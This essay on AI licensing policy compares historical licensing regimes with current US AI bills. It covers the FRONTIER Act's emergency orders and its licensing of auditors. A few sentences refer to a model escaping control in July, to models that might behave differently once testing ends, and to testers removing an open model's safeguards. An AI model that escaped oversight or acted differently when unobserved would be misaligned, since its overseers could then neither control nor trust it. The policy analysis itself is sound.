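American commercial reactors have not caused any known radiation deaths among the public, though nobody can say how many accidents licensing prevented. Blocking reactors also led to deaths where utilities burned coal instead, a risk the licensing system did not count when it assessed new reactors. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson's *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007) estimated that coal in Europe caused about 25 deaths from air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with fewer than one for nuclear power.

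### Which regime would an AI license resemble?

An AI license would probably most resemble aircraft certification. In both industries there are few developers, each new model usually builds on an earlier one, and the people who understand it best work for the company seeking approval. *Certified Safe* proposes adopting the FAA's procedure almost step by step. A developer would need permission before a large training run. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. It could release the model after passing every test.

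The scheme depends on experiments that are hard to design. *Certified Safe* itself lists writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable ways to test them among the main problems. Drug regulators can use clinical trials, which compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not, and outsiders can check the results without relying on the company's opinion. Aircraft engineers can at least use well-established physics. Regulators have much less established method or theory to rely on when they test whether an AI model would help with an attack or behave differently once testing ended.

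Fast turnover makes this worse. If a model stays competitive for six months, a ten-month drug-style review would outlast the product, and the five years Boeing needed would be far too long. Officials would come under pressure to accept the developer's own tests, or to approve each new model as a small change to the last. The FAA did both with the 737 MAX. MCAS also shows the danger of a late modification, and an AI developer can change a model's behavior after testing far more easily than Boeing could change a plane.

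Regulators are therefore most likely to fail by being too lenient with the leading developers, but they could also protect those developers from competitors at the same time. Officials would know the leaders' models and trust their methods, so a newcomer might wait longer under the same rules, as small drug companies did. If the law instead banned any release until the developer had proved its model safe, and the available tests were weak, applicants could pay for years while officials decided what would count as proof, as happened with reactors.

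## Which safeguards have kept licensing open to newcomers?

American states once granted exclusive privileges much as the Stuart kings had, but most stopped within a few decades. Their experience is the best evidence on whether a government can replace favors with open criteria, and on what happens when it chooses those criteria badly.

### How New York opened banking

Until 1838, anyone who wanted to start a bank in New York needed a charter, a special act of the legislature. *Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York* (Bodenhorn, 2004) describes the system. A law of 1818 barred everyone else from taking deposits or issuing banknotes, the printed promises to pay gold or silver that people used as money. Supporters said that having to apply to the legislature would deter swindlers, but it also let legislators sell their votes. In 1803 the promoters of an Albany bank set aside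 shares for legislators, which one man they approached called "open, palpable, barefaced" bribery. In 1812 the governor suspended the legislature for sixty days over bribes from another bank's lobbyists, but legislators granted that bank its charter soon after they returned.

New York's 1821 constitution required a two-thirds vote of the legislature for each bank charter, but this safeguard made matters worse by giving more members a vote worth buying. After 1829, Martin Van Buren's party added an insurance fund and inspectors, but it still chose who got charters and steered the shares to its supporters. Voters removed the party from power in 1837, during an economic slump, and the new majority passed the Free Banking Act the next year.

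Free banking was "free" in that anyone who met the requirements could open a bank, without an official deciding whether the town needed another. A banker needed a minimum amount of capital and had to deposit approved government bonds or mortgages with a state official, who supplied printed notes in return. If the bank refused to redeem a note in gold or silver, the official gave it ten days to pay and, if it didn't, sold the securities to repay the noteholders.

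Bodenhorn compared New York counties with Massachusetts counties of similar size and growth. New banks opened in the New York counties at about a fifth of the Massachusetts rate in the 1830s, but at 1.2 to 1.5 times the Massachusetts rate in the 1850s. This is good evidence that the act opened banking to newcomers, because Massachusetts made no comparable change in between.

Investment in banking did not rise to match, probably in part because the new banks had to tie up much of their capital in bonds. Outside New York City and Albany, the new banks lent $1.18 for each dollar of capital in 1849, while the older chartered banks lent $1.80. The older banks also kept their easier terms until their charters ran out. Parliament gave Mansell's glass patent a similar advantage over newcomers.

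Massachusetts opened banking to newcomers without a general law. According to Wallis's *Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption*, a tax on bank capital supplied over half of the state's revenue by the 1830s, so legislators gained by chartering more banks. A regulator that benefits from newcomers may admit them even if the law lets it refuse.

### When open criteria let in bad banks

Michigan passed a similar law in 1837, a year before New York, but it failed badly. *The Free Banking Era* (Rockoff, 1974) traces the different outcomes to the securities each state accepted. Michigan took mortgages on land at their stated value, so a founder could have friends certify a worthless plot and exchange the mortgage for banknotes. Banks there were also temporarily excused from redeeming notes in gold or silver. Noteholders lost roughly $1 million before the legislature suspended the law in April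 1838. When Michigan tried again in 1857 with stricter rules about securities, the frauds did not return.

Officials sometimes had their own reasons to overlook a bad security. In Minnesota, they accepted state railroad bonds at 95 percent of face value when the bonds were almost worthless in the market, because marking them down might have looked like a refusal to honor the state's debt. Massachusetts made the opposite mistake in 1851. The terms of its free banking law were so strict that no bank used it for eight years. Bodenhorn also attributes this to how easily bankers there could still get an ordinary charter.

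Jaremski (2010) finds in *Free Bank Failures* that almost 30 percent of 872 free banks failed and could not repay their noteholders in full, and considers the bond rules the underlying problem. But the losses were usually small. In Indiana they were often under 5 percent of a note's value. Rockoff puts the total for all the states through 1860 at about $1.85 million, less than noteholders would have lost from a single year of 2 percent inflation. Rolnick and Weber (1982) studied bank records from four states in *The Free Banking Era* and also reject the older view that free banking brought financial chaos.

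*Bank Deregulation, Competition and Economic Growth* (Ager and Spargoli, 2013) finds that, across the country, free banking laws raised the share of new banks by 35 percent and the share of failed banks by 137 percent, each relative to its average. It also finds that output per person grew faster in states with these laws, but this result is less certain because states with good prospects may have adopted them sooner.

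An AI model that passed a flawed test could do far more harm than a bad banknote, which could cost its holder no more than its face value, and it could harm people who had never used it. Open criteria are therefore safest where officials can measure the danger directly, as New York could once it accepted only sound bonds to back banknotes.

### Why a general law was not enough

States made similar changes for other businesses by passing general incorporation laws, which let anyone form a company by filing a certificate, without a special charter. Hilt (2017), in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, found that New York passed the first such law for manufacturers in 1811. Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois copied it, then repealed their versions. Some later laws were general only in name. Pennsylvania's 1836 law for ironmakers let the governor withhold approval, and several southern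 states let an official exclude anyone for any reason.

The larger weakness was that legislatures could still grant special charters on better terms. This ended only after a debt crisis. States had borrowed heavily for canals, railroads and banks, and had often given the companies special privileges to avoid raising taxes. By the summer of 1842 eight states had defaulted. Wallis counts twelve states that replaced their constitutions in the next ten years, and eleven of the new constitutions required general incorporation laws.

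Indiana went further in 1851 by banning special charters and requiring laws to apply uniformly throughout the state. Mendenhall and Hall report that general bills rose from 8 percent of bills passed in 1850 to 65 percent in 1855. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the economists Naomi Lamoreaux and John Wallis argue that general incorporation laws significantly opened access only where constitutions also banned special charters. Otherwise politicians could still reward their friends with exceptions, as Charles I did through the Statute's exemption for corporations.

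Businesses still influenced legislation after the ban. Companies that had once competed for private favors now had a common interest in the wording of general laws, and they organized to shape it. Open criteria can stop officials from favoring one firm, but they may still suit large firms as a group.

### What courts and damages can do

In 1624, Parliament let victims of monopolists recover treble damages, so a trader who lost £10 of goods could recover £30. The larger award made small cases worth bringing and made monopolists pay for wrongs that nobody took to court. If one victim in three sues and wins, damages for the actual harm alone would leave the monopolist with two-thirds of his gain, so they must be tripled to remove all of it.

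There seems to be no evidence that the threat of damages deterred any patentee. The Westminster soap company openly seized its rivals' goods in the 1630s. American antitrust law allows the same damages, and John Connor and Robert Lande estimated in *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012) that all American penalties for cartels, including these damages, totaled only 9 to 21 percent of the optimal level for deterring them. Their estimate depends on how many cartels escape detection, which nobody knows.

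Damages would help even less if officials had refused a developer a license. The Statute made the patentee, not the king, pay damages. Federal law generally does not allow damages for an official's discretionary decision, so a developer that won its case could usually expect only an order to reconsider, and its model might be obsolete by then.

Courts have been more useful when they struck down a licensing rule. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in forty years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. Courts ended two of those licensing requirements, for private investigators in Colorado and interior designers in Alabama. California also required hair braiders to hold a cosmetology license, although cosmetology schools mostly did not teach braiding, until a federal court freed them from the requirement. Judges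 would probably be more reluctant to overrule officials who warned of a catastrophe.

### Film censors and the burden of proof

In the early 1960s, Maryland required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state prosecuted him, though it agreed that the board would have approved the film.

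The Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because of the state censorship board's procedure. If the board banned a film, the theater could not show it until it went to court and persuaded a judge to allow it, and no law required the judge to rule promptly. In one earlier case, the film's distributor had needed six months to win. Few theaters would wait that long for one film, so the board's decision was usually final even if it was wrong.

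The Court allowed states to keep licensing films, but only under three conditions. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. The censor must also, within a short, fixed time, either issue the license or go to court to stop the showing. The court must then decide promptly, and any ban before its decision can last only for a brief, fixed period.

New York, Virginia and Kansas had closed their censorship boards by the end of 1966. Maryland set short deadlines and kept its board until 1981. Attitudes toward films were also changing, so the ruling was not the only cause of the closures, but a board that had to prove its case quickly had much less power.

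In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether the same rules would apply to AI licenses. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, the licensing system might need clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and officials would have to justify a refusal. But courts don't require all of these safeguards for rules that don't depend on what a speaker says, such as permits for large events in a park. Developers therefore can't rely on judges to impose them, though Congress could write them into a licensing law.

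Putting the whole burden of proof on the government would remove one of the main reasons for an AI license, which is that the developer knows more about its model than officials do. A law could instead divide the burden by first requiring the developer to supply the test results and access specified in published rules. Officials would then have a fixed number of days to show that the model failed a published condition. If they could not, the model would go on sale, even if it was dangerous.

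### Keeping the trade from judging its rivals

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a board of dentists that sent letters ordering people who offered cheap teeth whitening to stop. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry, and the board could have asked a court to decide but did not. Many of the whiteners obeyed the letters, and the board also urged shopping malls not to rent space to them.

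The board claimed the state's immunity from antitrust law, the same immunity that had protected California's raisin program in 1943. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that a board controlled by active members of the trade has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, not only its procedures, and must have the power to veto or change them. The supervisor must also actually use its authority, and can't be an active member of the trade. The dissenters argued that a state agency remains part of the state no matter who sits on it, and that judges would struggle to decide when members of a trade controlled a board.

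A 2021 update to *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons) describes a 2017 Mississippi law that created a commission to approve, veto or change new rules from many licensing boards. In 2020 the state let the commission review existing rules too. Louisiana created a similar commission in 2018. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, offers other states a model law, the *Sunrise & Sunset Occupational Licensing Review Act*.

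The ruling also helped at least one newcomer directly. Teladoc, which arranges medical appointments by telephone and video, challenged a Texas medical board rule that restricted its business. In 2015 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because the state supervised the board too little. In 2017 the legislature changed the law to allow such appointments more freely. But there seems to be no study of whether the new commissions have admitted more people to licensed trades.

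Antitrust law does not apply to federal agencies, so the ruling would not directly restrain a federal AI regulator. Its principle would still be useful if developers' staff wrote the standards or sat on a licensing panel, because someone with no stake in the market would make the final decision. But a regulator that is independent of the industry can still face political pressure. The commission in Mississippi answers to elected officials, who may want to favor their friends and donors. A regulator's habits also take time to change, as they did at the nuclear regulator after Congress separated it from the promotion of nuclear power in 1974.

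### Powers that end by themselves

The fourteen-year limit on invention patents in the *Statute of Monopolies 1623* ran from the first grant, so the king could not extend the term by issuing a new one. Once the term ended, competitors could enter without anyone's approval. A patent holder who wanted more time had to obtain an act of Parliament, as James Watt and his partner did in 1775 to extend Watt's steam engine patent to 1800.

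Congress also used fixed dates when it deregulated the airlines. The 1978 law ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes at the end of 1981 and its control of fares a year later, then abolished the board at the start of 1985. The airlines would have needed a new law to keep their protection.

State sunset laws sound similar but have accomplished much less. Since the 1970s, about 36 states have passed laws requiring regular reviews of agencies such as licensing boards. Thornton and Timmons found that about half of these states later repealed or suspended the reviews, which took a lot of time and money. Reviewers rarely recommended ending a license, and when they did, the legislature usually ignored the advice. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, but the legislature kept the licenses each time. Maryland's reviewers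 gave the same advice about foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012.

The few licenses that states abolished mostly had weak defenders. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths when it stopped licensing them, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers. Even so, people soon tried to bring back four of the eight licenses, and Alabama's barbers succeeded.

States have abolished more licenses recently. Kukaev and colleagues count 35 between 2015 and 2020, but Rhode Island removed 20 of them through a single budget law. Some of the others had little effect. For example, Idaho abolished its license for "cemeterians", which it had not issued for three decades. These changes resulted more from political campaigns against licensing than from routine reviews.

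Thornton and Timmons suggest a reason licenses are easier to create than to abolish. A new license usually exempts people already in the trade, so the supply of workers falls, and wages rise, only as those people retire. Abolishing the license lets newcomers in immediately. License holders therefore have more to lose from abolition than they first had to gain from the license, so they fight harder to keep it.

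It may be easier to stop an unnecessary license before anyone holds one. Some states require a "sunrise" review of each proposed license. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* found that trade and professional associations started at least 83 percent of these reviews, and consumer advocates only 4 percent. Reviewers overwhelmingly advised against the proposed license.

An expiry date for an AI license would carry a risk that the patent term did not, because the protection against dangerous models would end along with the barrier to entry. Congress could reduce this risk by setting an expiry date for each restriction on a particular developer, while keeping the testing agency and its powers permanent.

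### Safeguards with less evidence behind them

**Publication** lets applicants learn what officials want. Stern found that the FDA approved medical devices faster after it published objective guidelines, which is evidence that this helps. Publishing past decisions should help in a similar way, and it also makes unequal treatment easier to prove. Officials may respond by putting less in writing.

**A funded public advocate** represents people who cannot afford to follow a regulator's work. Many American states have such an office for electricity and telephone customers. Stephen Littlechild's *Stipulated Settlements, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (2009) found that agreements negotiated with Florida's advocate accounted for about three-quarters of the value of rate reductions from 1976 to 2002. Regulators might have ordered some of those reductions anyway. Winning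 lower prices from a monopoly does not necessarily help anyone enter its market, so an AI advocate would need explicit instructions to represent newcomers.

**Rival licensing bodies** give a rejected applicant somewhere else to apply, but they also let a careless firm choose its inspector. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, compares federal and state officials who take turns examining certain American banks. The federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as the state examiners did. If banks could choose their examiner, many would presumably avoid the federal one.

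**Limits on staff moving to industry** address the risk that officials will favor firms that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality. This doesn't show that a ban on such moves would work, and a ban could discourage AI specialists from taking government jobs, leaving officials more dependent on the developers' experts.

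### Openness and dangerous information

An AI regulator can't publish everything. If it released the exact questions it used to test whether a model could help build a weapon, developers could train their models to pass, and the questions themselves might help an attacker. A detailed explanation of why a model failed could help an attacker even more.

Courts faced this conflict in 1979, when the government persuaded a federal judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Mark and Scher recount that the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided who was right. The case shows that a judge may accept secrecy when the danger is concrete, and that the information can still get out before the courts settle the dispute.

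A regulator can publish its rules while keeping dangerous details secret. It could disclose what it tests for, what result counts as failing, how long each application took and who passed. The test questions could stay classified, and a security-cleared advocate and judge could check that officials had treated applicants alike. This would be slower than a fully open process, and a small developer that lost might still have to trust a lawyer who was not allowed to explain why.

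Other safeguards also conflict. Short deadlines leave less time for independent experts to check a model. Fixed criteria prevent favoritism but can miss a new danger, while a regulator free to add tests could use them to hold up a company it disliked.

### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards by how strong the evidence is that they keep a trade open. The order is a judgment, because some of the evidence is measured effects on entry and some is only one or two cases.

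| Rank | Safeguard | Evidence that it helps newcomers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open criteria, with a ban on special exceptions | Strong: many more new banks in New York and other states | Safety, if the test is poor |
| 2 | A fixed end date that takes a new law to extend | Fairly strong: airlines, and the lapse of press licensing in 1695 | Safety, if a needed power lapses |
| 3 | Prompt decisions, with the burden on government | Moderate: film censorship boards closed or had to act quickly | Safety, if officials cannot prove a real danger in time |
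| 4 | Published standards and decisions | Moderate: faster approval of medical devices | Secrecy |
| 5 | Independence from the trade, with active supervision | Limited: a clear legal rule, but few measured results | Speed and expertise |
| 6 | Ordinary courts and treble damages | Mixed: courts have ended a few licenses, but damages have little proven effect | Speed, and secrecy if evidence becomes public |
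| 7 | Funded public advocate | Indirect: lower utility rates, not more competitors | Speed |
| 8 | Limits on staff moving to industry | Indirect: evidence of the problem, not of the remedy | Expertise, and so safety |
| 9 | Rival licensing bodies | Weak for entry, with signs of leniency | Safety |
| 10 | Periodic sunset review | Poor: four decades of reviews seldom ended a license | Staff time |

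## Do the current AI bills contain these safeguards?

Of the four main bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed safeguards, but it doesn't require developers to get approval before a release. The public knows much less about how officials would decide whether to approve a release under the bills that require approval.

The bills are also at different stages. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's July text as the latest official version. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision may change some of its clauses. The SAFE AI Act exists only as a November outline and a December discussion draft. The table's FRONTIER column follows the July text. The other columns follow sponsors' statements and press reports, with a dash for any point those sources don't cover.

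| Question | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must officials approve a developer that meets published criteria? | No approval needed; large developers register | Approval needed, but — on when officials must grant it | Models must meet government standards; officials can block dangerous ones | Never for superintelligence; permits for other advanced AI |
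| Is there a deadline? | 30 days to decide a hearing on an emergency order | — | — | The pause ends when a regulator has rules, not on a set date |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The secretary of commerce | In effect, the developer | Shared | In effect, the developer |
| Which court reviews a refusal? | The federal district court in Washington, for final emergency orders | — | — | — |
| Are decisions published? | Final orders, with redactions | — | — | — |
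| Who pays the evaluator, and what tests its independence? | The developer hires an auditor that the Commerce Department licenses | Private auditors; payment — | Government evaluators | Government officials |
| Do thresholds get reviewed? | Every two years, but only upward | — | Sponsors say the law would adapt | The new department's secretary could change them |
| Does the power expire? | No, but each order does | — | — | The ban is permanent |
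| Is antitrust law preserved? | No clause | — | — | — |

The registration rule in the July text from the U.S. House comes close to an open-criteria license. A large developer would have to file a statement and pay a fee to lawfully build or operate a frontier model. But the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete one.

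The bill doesn't mention antitrust law, so that law probably still applies. But in 2007 the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit against investment banks because it conflicted with securities regulation. Congress avoided this uncertainty in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 by stating that antitrust law still applied. A similar statement would be most useful in the SAFE AI Act, since its draft would let officials limit how fast companies improve their models.

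The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises "strong government oversight and due process" under SAFE, and its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, promises clear rules. Neither promise specifies how long a decision would take or where a developer could appeal.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave officials the most discretion. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). After that, companies would need permits. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the new department's secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could inspect companies' data centers. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.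 Companies could then compete for the secretary's favor to develop any AI short of superintelligence.

An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress stated that new requirements should "not bar new entrants". That was a statement of Congress's opinion, so a company that officials had shut out could not have enforced it in court.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Normally the company would first have to get notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too imminent for that, the secretary could act at once but would have to explain why in writing.

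Every order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. If the company could remove the danger itself, the order must also explain how. The table shows what happens when a company waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order, which takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
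| 10 | Deadline for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

A company could shorten this by asking for a hearing on the first day. The secretary would then have to decide by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse no more than a week later.

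For the hearing, the secretary must give the company all the information behind the order. Anthropic had no such right in June, when the Commerce Department's letter did not explain its security concern. The secretary must also show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough evidence to support a reasonable belief, a fairly low standard. The secretary, who issued the order, also makes the final decision on it and can choose the hearing officer.

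Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. The company can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

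If the secretary never issues a final order, a court may never consider whether the provisional one was justified. The June shutdown lasted eighteen days. A similar shutdown could begin and end under a provisional order, which the secretary would not have to publish, unlike a final order. Congressional committees would still receive each order within three days and a report on all of them twice a year. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company must sue to get a court's review, and it may have to wait up to 45 days first.

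The act does limit repeated orders. The secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, and the company can challenge it in court. The company can also ask at any time for an order to be lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

Another clause might restrain the present practice more than the hearing would. It makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop an official from using another law, such as export controls, for that purpose.

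But officials could avoid the clause by claiming a danger too small to meet the bill's definition of catastrophic. If they said only that a model might help foreign hackers, they could argue that the clause didn't apply. They would then have more freedom to act against a lesser danger than against a catastrophic one. The clause also does little for a company that would rather agree to a quiet request than sue.

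### Licensing the auditors

Under the July text, the independent verification organizations that inspect the largest developers would need a license from the Commerce Department. To get one, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and its method for making developers correct problems. The department would have to find that the organization was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

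The auditor license is closer to a discretionary license than to one with open criteria. The department must write licensing rules within 180 days of the act's passage, but the bill sets no deadline for deciding an application and doesn't require the department to license every auditor that qualifies. The word "adequate" also gives officials a lot of discretion, especially when few people agree on how to test for catastrophic risk.

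In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would only partly do this, because the department would set minimum requirements for assessments but each auditor would propose its own tests. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same developer. Nothing in the July text stops a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it dislikes.

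The bill forbids payment that depends on the result for the simpler audits, which check whether a large company has followed its own safety plan. It leaves the payment rules for licensed auditors to the department. Anthropic's leaked draft bill similarly let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rule bars a developer from paying for a favorable result, but the auditor would still depend on the developer for its next contract.

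The penalties for a bad audit could push auditors away from unusual clients. A licensed auditor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. But it would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer failed to correct it. An auditor with several large clients would risk all that income by taking on one small company with an unfamiliar design.

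A shortage of auditors could then hold developers back, even if the government never refused them anything. The largest developers would need a report at least every six months. If all the qualified teams could complete only fifteen reports a year, as in the earlier example, five such developers would need at least ten of them. Extra reports after accidents or major changes to a model could use up the other five.

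Under the FRONTIER Act, this shortage would mostly affect the leading companies, because only they would need a licensed auditor. They wouldn't have to hire one until a year after the department had licensed an auditor with room for a client. After that, a company that grew into the top tier would have 90 days to find an auditor and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it failed. Under a law that required an audit before every release, newcomers would have to compete for the five remaining places.

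The bill has two partial remedies. Auditors could hire specialists for parts of an assessment, so a small team could handle more work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report each year on the number of licensed auditors, their capacity and any barriers to new auditors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomes GAO's yearly check on whether auditors remain independent as a lesson from finance. However, the bill does not require a similar report on barriers to new AI developers.

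### A newcomer applies under the MONITOR Act

Suppose a start-up called Tern has $150 million, spends $10 million a month and has no revenue. It has built a model nearly as capable as the leaders' and wants to publish the weights. Under the MONITOR Act, it would first need approval from a new regulator that relies on private auditors. The act's sponsor, Schiff, had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law to require them in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The example uses the FRONTIER Act's rules on auditors and model changes and hypothetical waiting times, so it shows what could happen under such a law, not what the MONITOR Act provides.

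Tern must first find out whether its model counts as advanced. If the test is computing power, the model might fall below the threshold, and Tern would be free to publish it. If officials can add models by name, a larger competitor could urge them to add Tern's. Amazon's warning about Anthropic's model shows how quickly officials may respond to a call from another company.

Suppose officials decide that Tern needs approval. Tern then looks for an auditor, but the leading developers have booked most of the qualified teams under long contracts. Others decline because anyone could remove an open model's safeguards, and the auditor might lose its license after a later disaster. Tern finds an auditor after two months, and by then it has spent $20 million.

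The audit takes four months and costs another $40 million. The auditor designed its tests for companies that run models on their own computers, so it asks how Tern would cut off a dangerous user, which Tern can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

Whether a model passes also depends on how the auditor counts benefits. Suppose the auditor estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model would contribute to a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. If the auditor expects $300 million in benefits, the model passes. But an established developer might persuade the regulator that auditors should count only benefits that existing models don't provide. If those are worth $50 million, the model fails.

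Tern passes, and the auditor sends its report to the regulator. A competitor now alleges that Tern trained its model on answers copied from the competitor's model. The allegation may be true and worth investigating, but it can delay Tern even if it is false. Officials could also delay Tern by asking for another test. If the law set no deadline, they could keep Tern off the market without refusing it a license. The decision takes three months, which leaves Tern with $60 million.

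If officials approved the model only for use on Tern's own computers, that might be a reasonable precaution. But under the FRONTIER Act's definitions, publishing the weights later could count as a substantial change that requires a new risk assessment. If Tern had to repeat the whole process, it would take another nine months and cost $90 million, which Tern doesn't have unless it finds investors or paying customers.

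If officials refuse approval, Tern could probably sue under ordinary administrative law, unless Congress had barred such suits. A judge can set aside an arbitrary refusal or order an agency to end an unreasonable delay. But even if Tern won, the agency would usually only have to decide again, and after six months in court Tern would have no money left.

The refusal might also be correct. If testers removed the safeguards and found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, Tern should not publish it. But if officials keep their reasons secret, outsiders, and possibly Tern itself, can't tell this case from one in which officials refused because a competitor complained.

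### Does procedure slow the response to danger?

A hearing that protects an honest developer also delays action against a reckless one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its final decision. Companies can then challenge the rule in court. But if a new model makes a test useless, officials may need a better one within days.

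Congress could exempt the AI regulator from these requirements, as it already has for most decisions about export controls. An exempt regulator could change its tests overnight, and a company couldn't get the change overturned on the grounds that officials had skipped the comment period. The secretary's power to redefine "advanced" AI, as Wilkins describes it, would partly achieve this. The FRONTIER Act takes a narrower approach. Its regulations would follow ordinary procedure, but its provisional orders would be largely exempt from court review. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the power to make the regulations as narrow.

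A full exemption may be unnecessary. Ordinary law already lets an agency skip public comment when it has good cause, such as an emergency, though a court can later reject the justification. An emergency order is faster still. It takes effect when the company receives it, and the hearing afterward limits how long a mistaken order can last.

Past delays often came more from regulators' reluctance to act than from procedure. No court or comment period prevented the Federal Aviation Administration from grounding the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, but the agency waited more than four months, until after a second crash.

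The June shutdown shows that acting quickly can also reduce safety. It took effect within hours, but for two weeks it kept cybersecurity firms from using Mythos to repair security flaws. A quick hearing might have produced a narrower order.

Dangers that are serious but not yet imminent pose a harder problem. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act would require reports of many incidents that have harmed nobody, such as a loss of control over a model, but would let the government act only on very large risks. After an escape like the one in July, officials would receive a report within 72 hours but could suspend the model only if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill requires this risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't define how likely it has to be. Officials might consider a 1 percent chance of catastrophe material, and a judge might disagree.

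Anthropic's draft met the same objection. It would have let the government block a model only if it posed a similarly large and imminent danger. Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). LawAI, a legal research group, had similarly wanted "somewhat stronger federal authorities" than those in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

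These critics object mainly to how much danger the government would have to prove, and Congress could change that standard without removing the hearing. Congress could let officials suspend a model for a few days on weaker evidence, but require them to convince a judge before extending the suspension. The hearing would then give a reckless developer no extra time, and an honest developer would lose days instead of months. Officials would probably stop more harmless models, and a series of short suspensions could still ruin a company like Tern unless the law also limited how often officials could impose them.
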